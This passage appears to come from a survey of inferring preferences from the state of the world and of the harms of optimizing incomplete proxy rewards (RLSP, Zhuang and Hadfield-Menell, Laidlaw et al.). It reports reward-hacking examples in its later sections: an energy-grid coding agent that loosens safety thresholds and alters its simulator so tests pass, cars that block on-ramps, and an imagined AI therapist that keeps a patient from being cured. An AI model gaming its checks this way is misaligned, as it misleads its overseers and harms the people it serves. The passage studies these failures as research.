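Shah and colleagues built these environments to display RLSP's properties, so the number of successes matters less than the reasons for them. Some of the inferred weights were wrong in ways the table doesn't show. RLSP inferred that Alice dislikes batteries, because that would explain a missing battery almost as well as a wish to keep the train running would. The mistake was harmless here, but in another house the same weights could lead a robot to get rid of the batteries.

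In all these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting state. When it instead treated every starting state as equally likely, it passed the same tests and also avoided breaking the far-away vase, because Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase.

RLSP also requires a value for T, the length of the unseen past. If T is too small, RLSP learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T is too large, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much the person valued the tasks, since somebody who collected only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

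Too large a T can still make the robot overconfident. In the simplified example, if Alice had made only two trips, the robot should be 80% sure that she is careful. A robot that assumes ten trips would be 99.9% sure, and might take long detours around a vase that she was about to throw away.

### Simulating backwards

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in a small gridworld. Deep RLSP, introduced in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), instead samples possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state. One neural network, the inverse policy, predicts the action Alice has just taken. Another, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the state in which she took it. Repeating these two steps produces a possible past.

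Each estimate of the gradient has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ and add up the features along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from where those pasts began, using the behavior that the current reward would produce, and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the second total from the first.

If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward simulations but broken in the forward ones. This difference raises the reward for intact vases. Learning stops when the backward and forward totals match.

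Deep RLSP also learns its features, by training a network to encode each state as 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. The reward is still a weighted sum of those numbers. Lindner and colleagues did not train a neural network to output the reward directly, because a single state contains too little information. Such a network might learn to reward being in exactly that state.

They tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on balancing a pole and on moving two simulated bodies, a "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". They trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. For comparison they used GAIL, an established imitation method, which also saw the expert's action and the next state. Two simpler versions of Deep RLSP ignored time altogether. AverageFeatures rewards similarity to the average of the observed states, and Waypoints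 rewards similarity to whichever one is closest. These are the average scores over three runs with 10 states:

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | -10 | -296 |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | -80 | -283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 58 | 813 |
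| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |

Deep RLSP did much better than GAIL at running, but simulating the past often added nothing. AverageFeatures easily beat Deep RLSP at running backward, probably because a state includes the speed of each joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah already specifies the task. GAIL's higher score in the first hopper test is misleading, since its hopper stood still or toppled slowly. Deep RLSP's pole score had a standard error of 333, about as large as the score, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

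Reasoning about the past mattered more for an unusual skill, balancing the cheetah on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from a single state, and neither simpler version came close. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive. They also found that the rewards inferred for such skills can fail as other proxy rewards do. The rewards worked when the agent optimized them weakly, but when it optimized them strongly, the cheetah tended to fall over or do flips.

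Deep RLSP also matched RLSP on the original gridworlds when given hand-made features. To balance the specified and inferred rewards, the researchers increased the weight on the inferred one until the robot's behavior changed. They could do this because they knew the specified reward was wrong, which a household robot would not know.

### How people read traces

People seem to make this kind of inference easily. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people gridworld rooms where someone had dropped cookie crumbs. The participants judged which of three corners the person was heading for and, if there were several doors, which one the person had used. The researchers' model sums over the paths that could have left the crumbs, much as RLSP does. Its predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.94,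 compared with 0.49 for a statistical model based on distances and the number of doors.

In a second experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken, and the doors and corners in their drawings closely matched the first group's judgments. People's answers matched the model less closely (0.76) when they judged whether two piles of crumbs came from one person or two. This could be a problem for RLSP, which assumes that a single person produced the state. For example, the state of a shared kitchen may be a compromise that nobody living there would have chosen.

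This ability may develop early. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger found that children use their understanding of physics to infer actions from indirect evidence. But Lopez-Brau and colleagues had told their participants that everyone walked straight to one goal, which may not be true in real rooms.

### What an arrangement leaves out

RLSP needs a model of how the world works to separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Deep RLSP removes only part of this requirement, because it still needs a simulator that runs forwards. When Lindner and colleagues used a learned model instead, the resulting behavior did not carry over to the real environment. Even the events of the last few minutes are hard to reconstruct from a photograph. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) calls that problem "structurally underdetermined" and adds heat and ultraviolet traces,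 which fade within seconds or minutes, to narrow the possibilities.

Recent household robots mostly rely on a language model's common sense instead of the simulation. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other furniture. Their system summarizes a person's earlier arrangements as a set of preferences, then uses these and the current arrangement to place new objects. It put 59% of the objects where the person had put them, compared with 44% for a language model given only one earlier arrangement and 37% for a smaller model given only the current one. Exact matches probably understate the system's usefulness, since human raters tolerated most variations.

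But the system does not model how objects got where they are, so a mug left in the fridge by accident can distort the preferences it infers. It may also need to account for why an object is in its place. A mug might be beside the kettle because Alice uses it every morning or because no other shelf is tall enough, and the two reasons lead to different predictions about where she would put it in her next kitchen. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) built a planner around four such reasons, including convenience and fit, and it produced arrangements close to those of their participants.

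Some good conditions exist without anyone's effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they value it. The same problem arises with the vase in the corner, but losing the oxygen would be far worse. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. A penalty on change would at least give the system some reason to leave the atmosphere alone.

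Bad conditions can also persist because nobody has time to fix them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. RLSP could in principle handle this, since a busy person's room would be messy whether or not he liked order, but it goes wrong if it assumes he had time to clean. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe the state of the world as an implicit choice among the states a person could have brought about, and they warn that a robot may get the set of options wrong. A tidy room was not among Bob's real options, just as the cheaper peanuts were not a real option for the shopper who never noticed them.

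Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, designed a system for rearranging objects in partly disordered rooms. It learns from a few of the user's past arrangements, consults a language model only about objects it is unsure of, and can leave an object unplaced. In two early tests, it did better than previous systems based on language models. One test used Ramachandruni and Chernova's set of arrangements made by real people. The other included misplaced objects and objects that should stay unplaced, but a language model had generated its users and rooms, and no people checked the preferences.

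Even if the robot infers a reward perfectly from the state of the room, that reward favors keeping the room as it is, while a chore requires changing it. This bias can help, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that holding unmentioned attributes fixed can make an incomplete objective safe to optimize. But adding the inferred reward to the chore's reward forces a trade-off between doing the chore and leaving things alone. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, from the conditions she maintains while doing it, such as keeping the vase intact. Only those conditions would constrain the robot. Observing several people might make the separation possible, since their tasks differ but none of them wants broken vases. The robot could also ask Alice when the two rewards conflict.

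Nobody had asked the robot in the apple test to pick apples, and Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should take up such tasks, since it might do them instead of the one Alice sets. Other researchers now pursue this ability deliberately. In one setup in *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model reads a log of where a person moves objects, such as a coffee filter at 8:20 each morning, and predicts what the robot should fetch next. The prediction is no longer useful if the person gives up coffee.

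A robot can use the same evidence more cautiously, to decide when to do a task someone has assigned. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a vacuuming robot sent camera images of a living room to GPT-4o. Before the robot started, GPT-4o worked out what the people there were doing and weighed a clean floor against disturbing them.

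## When optimizing an incomplete objective does harm, and what limits it

IRD and RLSP can each recover part of what a designer left out, but the robot's objective will often still be incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much harm a robot can do with such an objective. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person values, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Her utility U(s), which serves as the true reward, rises with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is the resources a state requires minus the resources available. C also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ.

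The robot's proxy utility includes only J of the L attributes. The robot moves smoothly through possible states, raising the proxy toward the maximum the constraint allows, or indefinitely if there is no maximum. In the paper's example, a recommender system optimizes ad revenue and engagement quality at the expense of content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility rises at first and then falls.

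A smaller example, not from the paper, makes the pattern easy to calculate. Let U = −(e^−s₁ + e^−s₂), so that each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. Let the constraint be s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and the proxy include only s₁.

| State (s₁, s₂) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2) | −2 | −7.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | −7.5 |
| (5, −5) | 5 | −148 |

Between (−2, 2) and (0, 0), the robot moves resources from something the person has plenty of to something she lacks. Past (0, 0), it continues the same transfer, and its score on the proxy keeps improving while her utility collapses.

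### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 1 applies if the robot settles at a final state s*. Every unmentioned attribute k is then at its floor, s*ₖ = bₖ. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. The final state can still be better than the starting one. In the example, if s₂ can't fall below 0, the robot stops at (0, 0), the best possible state. If the floor is −1, it stops at (1, −1), where utility is −3.1, still higher than at the start.

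Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm. The set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every u if and only if the following holds for every u, every proxy of this kind and every unmentioned attribute k: there is a number B such that, if bₖ < B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or lower. "Compact" means here that the set includes its boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. In other words, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

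The example shows how the proof works. With u = −10, any state whose utility is at least u has neither attribute below about −2.3, because e^2.3 is about 10. The two attributes add up to at most 0, so neither is above about 2.3 either. The set of these states is therefore bounded, and its highest proxy value is about 2.29, at (2.29, −2.29). If the floor of s₂ is below −2.29, the robot can lower s₂ past that point and raise s₁ further. The proxy is then higher than in any state in the set, so the robot has left the set and utility is below −10. The same argument works for −1,000, given a low enough floor.

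Without compactness, the harm may never occur. If U were s₁ + s₂, utility would be 0 at both (0, 0) and (1000, −1000), and the robot could raise s₁ forever without making the person worse off.

Unlimited harm thus requires a robot that optimizes completely (one that stopped at s₁ = 1 would have done some good), attributes that compete for resources, and an unmentioned attribute that can fall far enough. The paper's recommender example doesn't meet the last requirement. Its constraint limits the sum of the squared attributes to 100, so pushing diversity below zero frees no resources. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, utility ends at about 14, compared with a maximum of 20.

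### Two remedies and their combination

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy doesn't mention. The proxy can then be U itself with those attributes fixed at their starting values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the example, this prevents any loss, but it also prevents any gain, because the robot starts at (−2, 2) with no resources to spare and can't raise s₁ if s₂ must stay at 2. Penalties such as relative reachability serve a similar purpose without requiring a list of what to protect.

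Another remedy is to let the person check the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if she plans for the worst case, because the robot can improve the proxy by raising s₁ by 0.001 while lowering s₂ by 10. From (−2, 2), that move would bring utility to about −2,988. Worst-case planning kept the Lavaland robot out of the lava, but here it makes switching the robot off at once her best choice.

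Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a more useful answer by assuming an efficient robot, which never changes an attribute more than its gain on the proxy requires. The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the utility gained if the robot spends one more unit of resources on it. By Theorem 3, if the proxy includes the J most sensitive attributes, any improvement in the proxy near the current state also improves utility. In the example, the sensitivity of each attribute is e^−sᵢ. At (−2, 2) the sensitivities are 7.4 and 0.14, so the human tells the robot to raise s₁. At (0, 0) both are 1, and the human tells the robot to stop.

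The robot must also act slowly enough for her to keep up. If it raises s₁ by one unit a day and she checks once a week, it will have reached (5, −5) by the first check. With more attributes, the guarantee can end before the robot reaches the best state, because it holds only until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, even if some other attribute still has resources to spare.

Combining the remedies solves that problem in theory. At each check, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. Suppose the example had a third attribute of the same kind and started at (−3, 1, 2). The robot would even out s₁ and s₃ to reach (−0.5, 1, −0.5), then s₁ and s₂ to reach (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), and so on toward (0, 0, 0). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if U is concave and C is convex, which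 roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses at least as many resources. The method needs a robot that can leave attributes alone and a person who can rank them, and they admit that both are hard to achieve.

### Objections to the model

Compactness for every u is a stronger assumption than it looks. If utility had a lowest possible value, the set of states at least that good would include every possible state. Without floors, that set is unbounded and so can't be compact. The condition can therefore hold only if utility can fall without limit. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) paraphrased Theorem 2 as close to a tautology, saying that moving arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. The reviewer called the setting "too restricted to apply directly to any real RL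 problem" and asked for a simpler version with linear utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed to supply one, and the recommender example uses linear utility. According to the meta-review, NeurIPS accepted the paper because it formalizes an important issue in a novel way.

The model also excludes cases where improving one attribute improves another, since raising any attribute uses resources. A farm robot rewarded for its harvests over many years, for example, has a reason to protect the soil even if its reward doesn't mention soil. But a strong optimizer will make all such joint improvements early, and after that it faces the trade-offs in the model.

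Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to holding fixed the attributes that are missing from the proxy. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot would have to keep cutting it back. The remedy makes sense only where the robot causes every change. The same reviewer pointed out that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing U and C, and that anyone who knew U could give it to the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replied that they had not meant to suggest the remedies were easy to implement.

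The person only has to rank the attributes in the current state, which is much easier than describing U everywhere, so the objection about U is slightly overstated. In the example, U also becomes more sensitive to a neglected attribute as that attribute falls, which should make the problem easier to notice. But she can't rank an attribute she hasn't thought of, as Alice hadn't thought of lava, and community well-being might decline for years before anyone measured it.

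Another reviewer doubted that the model describes any real system, because engineers design and test each objective for one narrow task. This objection was fairer in 2020 than it is today, because companies now give AI agents much broader tasks.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

A reward model trained on people's choices is more likely to weigh attributes badly than to omit one entirely, because people judge whole responses and their choices reflect accuracy, politeness and much else. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) criticizes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies that omit attributes, and suggests studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than true utility.

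*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off differently from the person. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the set of possible states is bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind drives utility to η or lower if and only if utility is η or lower somewhere on the frontier. In the paper's restaurant example, the attributes are the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One end of the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and optimizing some proxy that rewards both attributes leads there.

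In the two-attribute example with floors of −5, the proxy 2s₁ + s₂ includes both attributes, but optimizing it still leads to (5, −5). Each unit moved from s₂ to s₁ adds two points and subtracts one. The proxy −(2e^−s₁ + e^−s₂) also doubles the weight on s₁, but with it the robot stops at about (0.35, −0.35), where utility is −2.12 instead of the maximum of −2. The linear proxy fails because it assigns the same value to each additional unit of s₁, however much there already is. Weighted sums of features, as in IRD and RLSP, have this weakness unless the features have diminishing returns.

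Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also show that a proxy can closely match true utility in all but a tiny share of states and still be highest in the worst state, though they consider this construction unnatural. It requires those exceptional states, because maximizing a proxy that was within ε of true utility in every state would lose at most 2ε of true utility.

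A more natural error is to reward steps toward a goal as if they were goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. A "common" state gives reward 0, an "instrumental" state gives −1, and a "terminal" state gives a large reward M. The agent can stay or try to move on, but it leaves the common state with only a small probability ε per step. From the instrumental state it can move to the terminal state, and from there it returns to the common state.

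With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, always moving on earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 points, a twentieth of M. Staying there forever then earns 5 proxy points per step, while moving on earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can cause this error, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen later. In one earlier experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward for the game Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder and never got the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps a patient practicing short periods of restraint, because a cured patient would provide no more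 reward. Such errors are most dangerous when an agent can rarely return to its real goal but can repeat a step toward it that has no value in itself.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) do not use attributes. They ask how much information about the true reward r* a proxy r̂ must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that reward only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and a very capable agent then learns its environment and maximizes the proxy.

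They compare two uninformed agents. An untrained robot acting at random will probably fall over and do no harm. A superintelligent robot maximizing a random reward would rearrange the world to suit it, which is likely to be catastrophic. They set a safety threshold V† between the true rewards that these two would earn and count anything lower as a catastrophe. To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

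I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · d(V† ‖ q)

I(r*; r̂) is the information the proxy carries about the true reward, and the designer must supply at least about that many bits. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number q is the average true reward from maximizing an uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability q.

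For example, suppose V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a billion. Then d is about 4 bits, and the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get much larger amounts for a coding agent by supposing that it might take terabytes to specify one safe course of events. The designer would need to specify millions or billions of these, because any given one is probably unattainable.

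The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of outcomes that share a reward, with p now the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that a cluster may be as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. This seems doubtful for broad clusters, because a capable agent could usually reach some outcome in which the power stays on and nobody has tampered with the safety limits. If p were 1/2 for such a cluster, the minimum in the illustration would fall to 8 bits, which rules out almost no objectives. Whether safe objectives are impossibly long thus depends largely on how well a learned reward generalizes.

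Their energy grid example shows why generalization may still fail. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator to make its code pass. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but could not list them all in advance.

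### Limiting optimization

If nobody can supply enough information, the alternative is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure make the agent do better than an uninformed one, however few bits the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the two-attribute example, the best level would stop the robot at s₁ = 0. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level, and limiting the agent also limits the good it can do. Marklund and colleagues hope that updating the objective during deployment, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, could avoid this loss, but their theory doesn't cover it.

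Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a way to set the limit. They start from the behavior that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy, which they call the base policy. A designer who had seen only states between (−2, 2) and (0, 0) would think s₁ an excellent proxy, because it rises and falls with utility there. In their definition, a proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. They prove that

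(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward improves by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the bound is negative, so the true reward may not improve.

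Developers of language models already penalize departures from a base policy, but they usually apply a KL penalty to the choice of each action. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, yet over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. They tested this in five environments. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better (in thousands for traffic and glucose):

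| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

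Optimizing the proxy alone always did worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars raised the proxy, average speed, by blocking the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Optimizing with the χ² penalty prevented such failures and beat the base policy in all five environments.

The pandemic simulation is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because its proxy leaves out the political drawbacks of some decisions. The penalty keeps the agent close to familiar behavior but gives the agent no information about what the proxy leaves out. In this simulation, training with the penalty avoided the harm but achieved only a small part of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

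The table also overstates how well each penalty would work in practice, because it shows only the best of several strengths, chosen using the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. The χ² penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, though. For the language model, the "true reward" was itself a larger reward model. The researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that, with enough optimization, the language model could hack it too.
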